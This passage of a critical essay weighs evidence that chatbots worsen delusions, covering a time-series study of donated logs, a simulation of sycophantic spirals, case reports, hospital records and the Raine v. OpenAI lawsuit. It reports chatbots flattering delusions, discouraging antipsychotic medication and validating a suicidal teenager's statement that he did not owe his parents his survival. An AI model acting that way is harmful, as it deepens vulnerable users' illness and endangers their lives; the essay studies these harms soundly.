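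Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, calls the name "Granger causality" misleading because the method detects which signals predict each other, not which mechanisms cause what. A falling barometer, for example, improves a forecast of rain even if you already know how much it rained yesterday, but holding the needle still won't prevent rain. Mehta and colleagues use "influence" to mean only statistical dependence over time. They caution that hidden confounders or a badly specified model could distort their estimates, which are therefore not definitive evidence of a cause. They still consider the method better than a correlation that ignores time, which is reasonable because a chatbot's reply cannot have caused an earlier message.

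### Four pathways

The model has four pathways of influence: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, from the user's earlier messages to the user's later ones, and from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. Each pathway has a running score, z, for the influence that remains from earlier messages. The score starts at zero in every conversation. Each delusional message adds 1, and the total shrinks by a fixed proportion at every turn, much as a drug leaves the bloodstream:

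new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

Here u is the number of delusional messages that have arrived along the pathway since the last turn, and λ is the decay rate. A turn is one message from whichever side is receiving the influence. The half-life, ln 2 ÷ λ, is the number of turns it takes for the influence to halve.

The scores then enter a prediction. For a user's message, the equation is:

log-odds of a delusion = α + β₁ × z(chatbot to user) + β₂ × z(user to user)

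Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a log-odds of 0 means a 50% chance and negative values mean a chance below 50%. The baseline, α, applies when no influence remains from earlier messages, and each β is the strength of a pathway. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. Each user has their own baseline and strengths, but all 19 share the same decay rates.

The table shows the estimates. The fourth column is β × e^(−λ), the influence that remains when the next message arrives. The last column is the average influence along each pathway across all messages in the logs.

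| Pathway | β (95% confidence interval) | Half-life in turns | Left at the next message | Average in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.27 (0.98 to 1.55) | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 2.57 (−3.16 to 8.31) | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| User to user | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.22) | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to chatbot | 1.24 (1.06 to 1.41) | 2.54 | 0.95 | 1.08 |

### What one delusional reply does

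For an average user at the start of a conversation, the baseline log-odds are −2.87, which is a 5.4% chance that the user's message endorses a delusion. If the chatbot then sends one delusional reply, the equation applies the decay before the user's next message, which reduces the reply's effect from 1.27 to 0.53. The log-odds rise to −2.34, a chance of 8.8%. Without the decay, the chance would be about 17%. If nothing else delusional happens, the chance falls to 6.6% for the user's following message.

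Even if every chatbot reply endorsed the delusion, this pathway would level off at about 0.92, and the user's chance of writing a delusional message at about 12%. That chance rises much higher only once the user starts writing such messages, because the user-to-user pathway then adds to it.

The early decay also weakens one of the study's main conclusions, that users have a strong but brief influence on chatbots while chatbots have a weaker, longer one on users. The coefficients are 2.57 for users' influence and 1.27 for chatbots', but both decay before they apply to any message. At the first message either side can affect, the figures are 0.59 and 0.53, so the remaining difference is that the chatbot's influence lasts longer.

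The 2.57 is also very uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from −3.16 to 8.31 in Mehta and colleagues' table, although they write that the intervals for all four pathways exclude zero. Chatbots do respond to what users write, but the strength of the response varied so much between the 19 logs that the average is hard to estimate.

The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest overall, averaging 1.08, nearly three times the next largest. For a quarter of the messages in the logs, it multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by more than seven. With the average coefficients, a chatbot has a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion at the start of a conversation. A long unbroken run of delusional replies would by itself raise that chance to about 81%. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it. Developers train language models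 to produce text that fits what came before, including the chatbot's own earlier replies. Mehta and colleagues therefore want safety tests to check whether a chatbot can recover after it has sent a harmful message.

This is plausible, and researchers could check it more easily than any other part of the model. They could edit one of the chatbot's earlier replies, generate the next reply again and see what changes, without putting anyone at risk. The ethical objection to experiments applies to the two pathways that lead to the user.

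### A very large test statistic

Mehta and colleagues fitted the model with and without the chatbot-to-user pathway to decide between echo and amplification. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the data, was −128,601.92 with the pathway and −130,105.75 without it. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference, or 3,007.66. The pathway adds three parameters, so any value above about 7.8 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

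The statistic is large mainly because there are so many messages. Removing the pathway can change only the predictions for the users' messages, and there are 180,921 of those. On average, the fuller model gives what the user actually did a probability only about 0.8% higher in relative terms, so a prediction of 80% would become 80.7%. This average can hide a larger effect at a few important moments, because most user messages are ordinary and easy to predict. The coefficients are a better guide to the size of the effect, and for a single reply they give the rise from 5.4% to 8.8%.

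The bigger problem is that the test compares only two models, and neither includes a factor that could influence both the user and the chatbot. The result is good evidence against this particular form of pure echo model, but it isn't evidence against a shared influence, because nobody fitted a model that includes one.

### Something that moves both speakers

Elvira gives a medical example in which breathing affects both heart rate and blood pressure. Even in a simplified system where heart rate and blood pressure don't affect each other, an analyst who records both but not breathing may find that one Granger-causes the other. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) notes that Granger warned of this problem. It also arises with yes-or-no data like the delusion labels. In simulations for *Tail Granger causalities and where to find them* (2020), leaving out a common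 driver made series that did not interact falsely appear to influence each other in both directions, and a likelihood-ratio test did not prevent this.

In a chat log, the common driver could be the topic. The user and the chatbot are both more likely to write something impossible when discussing faster-than-light travel than when discussing dinner. Role-play that the annotator mistakes for sincere belief would have the same effect, as would a manic episode that lasts for weeks, if the chatbot goes along with whatever the user brings up.

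An invented example shows how strong the illusion can be. Suppose a user spends half their time in a deluded phase and half out of it, with each period lasting for many messages. During the deluded phase, the annotator flags 50% of the user's messages and 80% of the chatbot's. Outside it, the annotator flags 5% and 10%. Suppose also that the chatbot's messages reflect the phase but have no effect on the user.

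Now look only at moments when the user's last message was not flagged:

| Chatbot's last reply | Moments in 2,000 | User's next message flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 495 | 41% |
| Not flagged | 955 | 10% |

The chatbot's reply appears to quadruple the chance of a delusional message from the user, but only because it gives information about the user's phase that the user's last message did not. Accounting for more of the user's earlier messages would shrink this apparent effect. The model by Mehta and colleagues does include earlier messages, but the influence of the user's own messages has a half-life of only 2.4 turns, and the model resets with each new conversation.

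The resets matter because conversations are typically short, with a median of 14 messages reported by Moore and colleagues. A person who believes in a divine mission on Monday night probably still believes in it on Tuesday morning, but the model starts Tuesday's chat at their personal baseline. That baseline is the same for the whole log, including any ordinary months before the delusion began. The model therefore cannot directly represent a bad month, and may attribute some of that month's effects to the messages.

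The difference between the two directions cannot show who drove the delusion, because a shared topic may not affect both speakers alike. It could easily have a more lasting effect on a chatbot's wording than on a user's. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, considered a similar argument about friends who seem to influence each other and used simple examples to show that unequal regression coefficients cannot identify causal effects.

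### How the labels could create influence

Labelling errors could make an echoing chatbot look influential even without a change of topic. The analysis is meant to measure what the chatbot's messages add beyond the user's own past. But that past is represented only by labels, and about a third of the annotator's flags for user delusions were wrong in the hand-checked sample. Even the human coders agreed only moderately on this code (kappa = .53). If a user expresses a delusion and the annotator misses it, the chatbot's approving reply may still get a flag. That flag then provides information about the user that the user's own label lacks.

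*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that controlling for an imperfectly measured variable can produce very high false-positive rates, approaching 100% in some large samples. More messages would therefore not help. *Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality* (2007) shows mathematically that noise alone can make one series appear to drive another. Noise can also hide real influence. When Elvira added heavy noise to a simulated chain of five variables, a standard Granger analysis detected only 38% of the true links. The labelling errors could therefore have biased the estimate in either direction.

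A second difficulty is that the annotator saw the three earlier messages as context, and these could affect the label. If a user writes "Yes, exactly, go on" after the chatbot announces that the user has awakened a conscious machine, the annotator might well flag the message as endorsing a delusion, but the same words after a reply about dinner would be harmless. The label on the user's message then depends partly on the chatbot's message, which would look in the model like the chatbot influencing the user.

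When the two sides take turns, the three messages before a user's message include the chatbot's last two replies. The annotator therefore saw each reply when labelling the next two user messages, which is where 82% of the reply's total direct effect on the user falls, by the model's decay rate. This overlap may be a coincidence, since people mostly respond to what they have just read. And sometimes the context makes the label right, because a person who says yes to a delusion may really be endorsing it. But the hand-checking could not have exposed labels wrongly swayed by the chatbot's replies, because the human coders saw the same three messages. I don't know how much of the estimated influence comes from such labels. Relabelling a sample of user messages with the chatbot's side hidden would give some idea, though short ones would be hard to judge that way.

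### A spiral among perfect reasoners

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) is a theoretical study of whether flattery could lead even a perfectly logical person into a false belief. Its simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

The user starts undecided between two possibilities, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round, the user states an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it accurately. When it replies sycophantically, the chatbot reports whatever would best support the opinion the user just stated, even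 if it has to make it up. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates their confidence accordingly.

Each report multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so the user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood once 12 more reports have supported it than supported the truth. Chandra and colleagues call reaching that level of confidence a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the users ended up certain of the falsehood, because whichever opinion they happened to state first tended to grow stronger. Even a chatbot that flattered in only one reply out of ten caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one. A chatbot that made up evidence at random caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one, so the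 harm from sycophancy was not due to false evidence alone.

Two remedies helped only partly. A chatbot that could report only true evidence still caused spirals by reporting it selectively. Users who knew that the chatbot might be flattering them did much better, but moderate flattery still misled some of them. Very frequent flattery misled fewer because users noticed it.

Chandra and colleagues varied only the chatbot's sycophancy, so within the simulation, sycophancy causes the spirals. But the simulation cannot help decide between echo and amplification in the donated logs, because its users are designed to respond to the chatbot. They never sleep badly, talk to a friend or look anything up. The simulation does show that people need not be careless or irrational to be drawn into a false belief this way.

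The model's results also depend on what users believe at the start. These users begin at 50%, which is reasonable for someone with real doubts about a vaccine, but few people start out undecided about whether they are a prophet. A user who began 99.9% sure of the truth would state it in almost every round, and a sycophantic chatbot would confirm it. Chandra and colleagues report that spirals are less common when users start out more confident in the truth, though more sycophancy still makes spirals more common. The model is therefore better at explaining how a suspicion grows than where a very strange one comes from.

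It also doesn't fit easily with the estimates from the logs. A Bayesian user never forgets evidence, and the spiral depends on dozens of replies adding up. In the model by Mehta and colleagues, most of a reply's direct effect on the user is gone after two more user messages. Both results could be right, because one concerns what users believe and the other what they write. Mehta and colleagues also could not have found a build-up over weeks of separate conversations, because their model resets to zero at the start of each one.

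## What do case reports, case series and patient records add?

The order of messages in a log shows little about what else was happening to the user. Clinicians can find out how much a patient slept, which drugs they took and whether they recovered once the conversations stopped. Clinicians also have long experience judging whether a particular exposure made a patient ill, because the question comes up whenever someone may be reacting badly to a medicine.

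### How doctors judge cause in one patient

Suppose a woman develops a rash two days after starting an antibiotic. It fades when she stops the tablets and comes back within hours when she takes them again. She has no other allergies and hasn't changed her soap. Most doctors would blame the antibiotic even without a comparison group, because they can compare the same woman on and off the drug.

The judgement that the tablets caused the rash rests on four facts: the rash followed the tablets, it faded when they were stopped (a "dechallenge"), it returned when they were restarted (a "rechallenge"), and nothing else could have produced it alone. This method works well for reactions that start and stop quickly. Psychosis is harder to assess this way because it can build up over weeks, and episodes can end and recur without any change in the suspected cause.

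Assessors without a fixed procedure can disagree widely about whether a drug caused an adverse event, according to *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, so researchers have developed scales for judging this. *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales* (Zaki, 2011) describes the two most widely used. One is the Naranjo scale, on which an assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points. A case gains 2 points if the event followed the drug and 2 more if it returned when the patient took the drug again. It loses 1 point if something else could have caused the event by itself, and gains 2 if nothing else could. A total of 1 to 4 makes the drug a "possible" cause, and 5 to 8 a "probable" one.

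The other scale, from the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala, uses categories instead of points. A drug is a "probable" cause only if disease or other drugs are unlikely to explain the event. If they could also explain it, the drug is a "possible" cause.

Nobody designed these scales for chatbots, and *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* notes that no single method is universally accepted even for drugs. One Naranjo question is whether a test found a toxic concentration of the drug in the patient's blood. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is the chat log, which records the exposure word by word, but nobody knows how much flattery would be harmful.

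### A woman looking for her brother

The case of a 26-year-old woman described by Pierre and colleagues is a good test because her doctors read her chat log and she fell ill twice. She was already short of sleep when she asked ChatGPT whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". Over another sleepless night, she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her real brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. She was in a psychiatric hospital several hours later.

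The log shows that the chatbot encouraged her before her admission, and a clinical interview could hardly have recovered the exchange so exactly. It also shows that she herself asked about a hidden digital brother. Someone grieving and curious could have asked that, but so could someone already becoming deluded, so we can't tell from the log when the delusion began.

In hospital, her doctors withheld her stimulant (methylphenidate), tapered her antidepressant, tried three antipsychotics in turn and gave her a sedative for sleep. Her delusions resolved and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant. She resumed using ChatGPT, which she now called Alfred. Three months after the first episode, when air travel had left her short of sleep, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother,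 and also that ChatGPT was "phishing" her.

This has the form of a dechallenge followed by a rechallenge. Pierre and colleagues did not score the case on a scale, but the table shows how a generous assessor and a strict one might score it. The generous assessor counts earlier press stories as previous reports and takes the recovery and relapse at face value. The strict one gives no points where other changes could explain the result. The last column applies the generous reading to the stimulant. The four remaining questions on the scale would add no points.

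| Naranjo question | Chatbot, generous | Chatbot, strict | Stimulant, generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it appear after the exposure? | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the exposure resumed? | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Could something else alone have caused it? | −1 | −1 | −1 |
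| Is there objective evidence that it happened? | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The chatbot is therefore a probable cause on one reading and a possible cause on the other. Under the Uppsala categories, it can only be a "possible" cause, because sleep loss or the stimulant could also explain the psychosis. She stopped and restarted the stimulant and the chatbot at around the same time, so both get 6 points and no scale can separate their effects.

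The relapse is also weaker evidence that the chatbot caused her delusions than it seems. By then ChatGPT had switched her from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. If the suspected cause is a chatbot's validation, GPT-5 was a little like a placebo. The Naranjo scale subtracts a point when a reaction returns on a placebo, because this suggests that the reaction can occur without the drug.

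Pierre and colleagues accept that the second episode supports a coincidental role for chatbots. But they conclude from the first log that chatbots "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions. "Clearly" is too strong, because the log shows a chatbot encouraging a delusional idea but can't show whether she would have become psychotic that night without it. In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, an outside expert, the Columbia neuropsychiatrist Amandeep Jutla, doubted that the chatbot had caused the psychosis by itself.

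### When the drugs came first

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose illness has a more obvious explanation. He had taken about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, some liquid psilocybin, about a gram of ketamine, two lines of cocaine and four beers at a recreational event. He slept about five hours in total over six nights. He had no psychiatric history.

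His ChatGPT transcript begins after the drug use and runs until he was in the emergency department, waiting for doctors to detain him. GPT-4o gave him some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But it also told him that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment", and when he asked what mania was, it replied, "You're not broken. You're expanding". Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

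His recovery doesn't establish whether ChatGPT contributed to his illness. The ward's care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT", but staff also gave him sleeping tablets and the antipsychotic olanzapine, and he was no longer taking recreational drugs. He later came off olanzapine in a private hospital and kept improving. That suggests he didn't need the antipsychotic for the last part of his recovery, but time and staying off recreational drugs could explain the improvement as well as not using a chatbot could.

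The evidence is better that the chatbot influenced one of his decisions, which was to refuse olanzapine in the emergency department. He cited advice from a chatbot when he refused, and in the transcript ChatGPT discourages him from taking the drug. But people in a manic state often refuse medication, and he refused olanzapine again in the private hospital, after his care plan had restricted ChatGPT. He might therefore have refused it the first time anyway.

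After recovering, the man gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. Anyone with a log can run a small counterfactual test like this to see how another model replies, but it can't show whether the man would have followed that advice. Shah and Morrin also acknowledge that he may have told ChatGPT how to behave in a separate chat that they could not read.

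*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes another case involving medication. The patient, a 19-year-old man, already believed he was receiving coded messages about a "mission" before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses of his antipsychotic. His doctors switched him to long-acting injections, and his delusions weakened over about three months. The improvement closely followed the injections, but his chatbot use also fell over the same period.

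The chatbot clearly did not start this illness, but it may have prolonged it by leading the patient to take less of an effective drug. Nobody can measure how much a compliment strengthened a delusion, but doctors could check whether a patient took less of a drug with blood tests.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes another case, in which the parents of a 13-year-old girl found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months before she reached hospital with mania. The log therefore places the start of the exposure well before the crisis. The chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a family history of mood disorder, had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks and probably had a viral illness. About two months later she had a depressive episode, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. The later depression makes it more likely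 that she would have developed the disorder without the chatbot. She recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to the chatbot, which could have brought the disorder on sooner.

Whenever doctors take a full history, they seem to find other possible causes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists another published case, a 41-year-old man with a previous substance-induced psychosis who had been taking hormone supplements and hardly sleeping. Chatbots may still have played a part in such cases, because several causes can combine, but the other possible causes make a single case a poor way to measure what a chatbot contributed.

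More case reports of this kind would not fix the problem either, because psychiatrists tend to write up patients whose chatbot use is striking. A man who became psychotic while using ChatGPT to plan his meals would be unlikely to appear in a published report.

### Searching the notes of 54,000 patients

A search of hospital records can include that man, because it starts from everyone the hospital treated. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched records from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that they had more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 patients, dated from September 2022 to June 2025. They looked for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", along with twenty misspellings that ChatGPT suggested.

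The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that 38 patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences of chatbot use. Worsened delusions were the most common, with 11 cases. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or questions about self-injury, and five involved patients with eating disorders who used chatbots to fixate on calories. Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or for company, and 20 had used them for practical tasks.

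The patient records include constructive uses, which is an advantage over the donated logs, since those come only from people who report harm. But the Danish percentages are hard to interpret. Only 126 of about 54,000 patients, or 0.23%, had a note that mentioned a chatbot. In surveys, roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for mental health, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*. Those surveys covered the general public in Germany and the UK, or chatbot users in the US, so the share among Danish psychiatric patients could be much lower. Even if it was only 5%, that would be about 2,700 patients, and fewer than one in twenty of them would have had their chatbot use noted.

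A patient was counted only if they mentioned the chatbot and a clinician thought it worth recording and used one of the listed words. Staff in these services do not routinely ask about chatbots. A note about "Gemini" or "an AI app" would not have matched. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that patients sometimes say they use a chatbot but not what they have told it.

These omissions are unlikely to be random. A psychiatrist has more reason to record that a chatbot agreed with a patient's paranoia than that it suggested a recipe. The 38 harmed patients are 30% of the 126, which is probably far above the share of all chatbot users in the service who came to harm. The count of 38 is probably too low, however. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg", which is reasonable, but the notes must also have missed a great many patients who used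 chatbots without trouble.

The researchers found a clear increase over time in notes about potentially harmful use, which Østergaard attributes partly to greater staff awareness. In its announcement, the university first says that the study shows a risk of worsening illness, and only later adds that it does not document a direct causal relationship. Some of the 38 cases could also be symptoms of illness, such as when a patient who is already suicidal asks a chatbot about methods of self-injury.

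### The three groups at Vanderbilt

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Zachary Bergson and colleagues then searched notes in the center's records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI. They kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and discarded incidental matches, which left 73 people.

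Two raters sorted these patients into three groups. They classified 28 as "AI psychosis", meaning that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis. Another 17 had used a chatbot neutrally, for instance to search for recipes. The other 28 had delusions that involved AI but no documented chatbot use. The raters agreed on 86.1% of their decisions, and a third researcher settled the rest.

| | AI psychosis (28) | Neutral use (17) | Delusions about AI, no documented use (28) |
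|---|---|---|---|
| First psychotic episode | 17 (60.7%) | 3 (17.6%) | 8 (28.6%) |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57.1%) | 14 (82.4%) | 22 (78.6%) |
| Earlier psychiatric medication | 25 (89.3%) | 16 (94.1%) | 24 (85.7%) |
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |

The patients with delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use are a reminder that AI can become part of a delusion the way television does. Counting every psychotic patient who talked about AI as a victim of a chatbot would have doubled the number of cases. Some of the patients with no documented use may still have used chatbots.

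The main finding is that first episodes were much more common in the AI psychosis group than in the neutral group. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable to chatbots that worsen symptoms. The two groups were about the same age, so age does not explain the difference, but the way doctors take a history might. When someone becomes psychotic for the first time, doctors want to know what has changed in recent weeks, and a new habit of talking to ChatGPT all night is an obvious candidate. When a patient who has had schizophrenia for ten years relapses, the illness is enough of an explanation, so doctors may not ask about chatbot use.

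Comparing the groups cannot show that chatbots worsen psychosis, because the raters formed the groups by judging whether chatbots had done so. All 73 patients also had a psychotic disorder, so the sample includes no chatbot users who stayed well. The comparison can show how patients whose notes linked a chatbot to their symptoms differed from the other patients.

Patients described as "first episode" may still have a psychiatric history. Of the 28 patients in the AI psychosis group, 17 were in a first psychotic episode and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. At least five patients were therefore in both categories, presumably because their earlier stay was for something other than psychosis. Nearly all patients in the group had taken psychiatric medication.

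Bergson and colleagues also classified the chatbot's role, using a typology that Torous and two co-authors had proposed. They rated the chatbot as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and as the object of the delusion in six. Only three were "catalyst" cases, in which the chatbot brought on new symptoms in someone previously healthy, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients did not fit that category. This fits Torous's remark to Harvard that what clinicians see seems very different from the cases in the popular press.

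None of the 28 cases counted as "coauthor", in which the user and chatbot develop a harmful story together through repeated exchanges. Yet many psychiatrists and the donors describe this pattern. The most likely reason is that clinical notes rarely contain the exchanges. A doctor may write that the patient believes ChatGPT has chosen him, which fits "amplifier" or "object", but only the log could show how the belief developed. The planned comparison of logs with treatment records at UCSF and Stanford could help.

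In their discussion, Bergson and colleagues wrongly describe the published rate of 0.013% as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis. They divided the 28 patients by all 215,712 people who had received mental health care, and they do not report how many of those people had a psychotic disorder. The rate among those who did must be higher, and it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's estimate for its weekly users.

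### What relatives see

Hospital records miss people who never see a psychiatrist. Of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, only 29.7% mentioned a visit to a health professional. The Human Line Project collected the accounts between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026, and the researchers removed duplicates and those with too little detail. Of the 185 that remained, 95 came from affected people and 90 from others, mostly close relatives and partners.

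Among the 102 accounts that clearly described delusions, raters found that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 (49.0%). This is lower than the logs might lead us to expect, but accounts can leave things out, so the figure is better read as the share of those accounts that mentioned validation. Relatives, for example, may never have read the conversations. They mentioned validated beliefs in 25.6% of all their accounts, compared with 37.9% of affected people's accounts, and only one relative described a chatbot encouraging harm, compared with 20 affected people.

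Of the 83 accounts without clear delusions, only nine described validation. The apparently strong association between validation and delusions is nearly true by definition, because the chatbot has nothing to validate if an account describes no unusual belief.

On most other points, relatives described worse situations:

| | Affected people (95) | Relatives and others (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
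| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| First appearance of a mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |

The two columns mostly describe different people. The relatives wrote about an older group, with a median age of 38 against 30, who were more likely to use ChatGPT and less likely to use Character.AI. The differences between the columns therefore don't establish that affected people play down their problems, though some probably do.

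Part of the gap also comes from the questionnaire. The relatives' form had a question about whether the person had isolated themselves, so isolation unsurprisingly appears in many of their answers. It had no question about earlier diagnoses, which is why only 8.9% of the relatives' accounts mention a diagnosis. Morrin and colleagues give a combined figure of 32.4% for previous mental illness, which is almost certainly too low. The 54.7% among people who wrote about themselves is more informative.

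The same omission weakens the finding that 44.9% of all accounts described a new mental illness. Relatives supplied most of these cases, and nobody had asked them whether the person had been ill before. The raters also found this difficult to judge, and their agreement was low (kappa = .35). We therefore can't use these accounts to estimate how often chatbots are involved in a first illness.

### Why so many cases began in mid-2025

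Only 86 of the 185 accounts gave a usable date for the harm, and most of those harms began between April and September 2025. A cluster like this is the sort of safety signal that leads drug regulators to look for a faulty batch. The sycophantic GPT-4o update and ChatGPT's new memory of earlier chats, both from April 2025, are obvious possible causes. Morrin and colleagues mention both, but note that the cluster may simply reflect growing use of chatbots.

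The timing fits the sycophantic update only loosely, because OpenAI withdrew it within days. The update could have started delusions that people noticed months later, but new cases in August would need a longer-lasting cause, such as the memory feature or GPT-4o's general tendency to flatter. The Vanderbilt records don't help much, because although 24 of the 28 AI psychosis cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, about 23 of the 40 months searched also fell after it, and chatbots had many more users by then.

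Growth in users can explain why there were more cases in mid-2025 than in 2024, but not why there were fewer at the end of 2025, since people did not stop using chatbots that autumn.

Press coverage could have produced a peak, because the big stories about chatbot delusions ran from May to August 2025. An article can lead a reader to see an illness that began before it was published as harm from a chatbot, and to report it. Someone whose trouble built up gradually may also date it to when they first read about the problem. People whose delusions ended in 2023 had no such coverage to prompt them at the time, and may not have thought to report them later.

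The survey's dates alone could have created the cluster. Imagine that six people become ill in each month of 2025, or 18 a quarter, and that all of them would eventually fill in the form if it were open. It takes time to recognise what has happened, so of each month's six, one is ready to report after two months, one after three, and so on up to seven. The form is open from August to January.

| Quarter of 2025 | People who became ill | People who reached the form while it was open |
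|---|---|---|
| January to March | 18 | 6 |
| April to June | 18 | 15 |
| July to September | 18 | 12 |
| October to December | 18 | 3 |

Three quarters of the reports now fall between April and September, although the illness was equally common all year. The delays are invented, but delays of several months are plausible because symptoms in the real accounts lasted a median of four months. People who became ill in November had hardly any time to recover and write in before the researchers' data ended.

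GPT-4o, the sycophantic model, may still have caused a real rise that the survey dates then exaggerated. Comparing products could help test this. ChatGPT appears in 126 of the 185 accounts, and if onsets among users of other chatbots were concentrated in the same months, a change to ChatGPT is unlikely to be the main reason. There may be too few dated accounts to make this comparison. Donated logs could supply better dates, because they can show when a user first wrote about a delusion and often which model replied, but a collection that closes in January will still underrepresent people who became ill in November.

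## What can transcripts from lawsuits establish?

Lawyers can obtain records that donors and clinicians cannot, because during discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, a court can order a company to hand over what is on its servers. Until then, the public mostly sees the passages that either side has chosen to quote.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, both sides have described the same chat log. Adam Raine's parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his devices after his death, and in August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They claim that ChatGPT was a defective product, that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers, and that the company was negligent.

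### The passages each side chose

The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, follows Adam from geometry homework in September 2024 to the night he died in April 2025. It quotes many of his messages, some timestamped to the minute. On 27 March, he wrote that he wanted to leave a noose in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, adding, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

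OpenAI's public objection, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), is that the complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context", not that the quotations are invented.

In its answer to the complaint that November, OpenAI made its own selection from the chat history (Insurance Journal, 2025). The company argued that Adam had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it, that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described people around him ignoring his cries for help. OpenAI said a full reading of the history shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT".

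The complaint supports part of this, since it quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Other messages could help either side. In March, Adam wrote that he had tried to let his mother see a mark on his neck and that she hadn't said anything. OpenAI can present this as an unanswered cry for help. The family can point to ChatGPT's reply that his pain was invisible to the one person who should be paying attention, but not to ChatGPT. The log contains only Adam's account of the moment, so it can't show whether his mother saw the mark.

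Complaints are also less exact than logs. Edelson PC gives two dates for the exchange in which ChatGPT told Adam that he didn't owe his parents his survival. The firm dates it to five days before his death in one paragraph and to the day before in another. The lawyers behind the seven suits of November 2025 made similar errors in a petition that accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). They give one man's age as both 32 and 26. They also list "AI-related delusional disorder" among the harms in all eight cases the petition covers, including Adam's. But the messages in the Raine complaint are about despair, not delusions, so a researcher who counted cases of delusion from the petition would get the wrong number.

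### Counts without a denominator

Both sides also rely on counts:

| Count | Side that gives it | What a reader would need to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| 213 mentions of suicide by Adam | Family | How many messages he sent |
| 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT | Family | How many were in warnings or referrals to help |
| 377 messages flagged for self-harm | Family | How many messages the system scanned |
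| More than 100 referrals to help | OpenAI | How many messages called for one |

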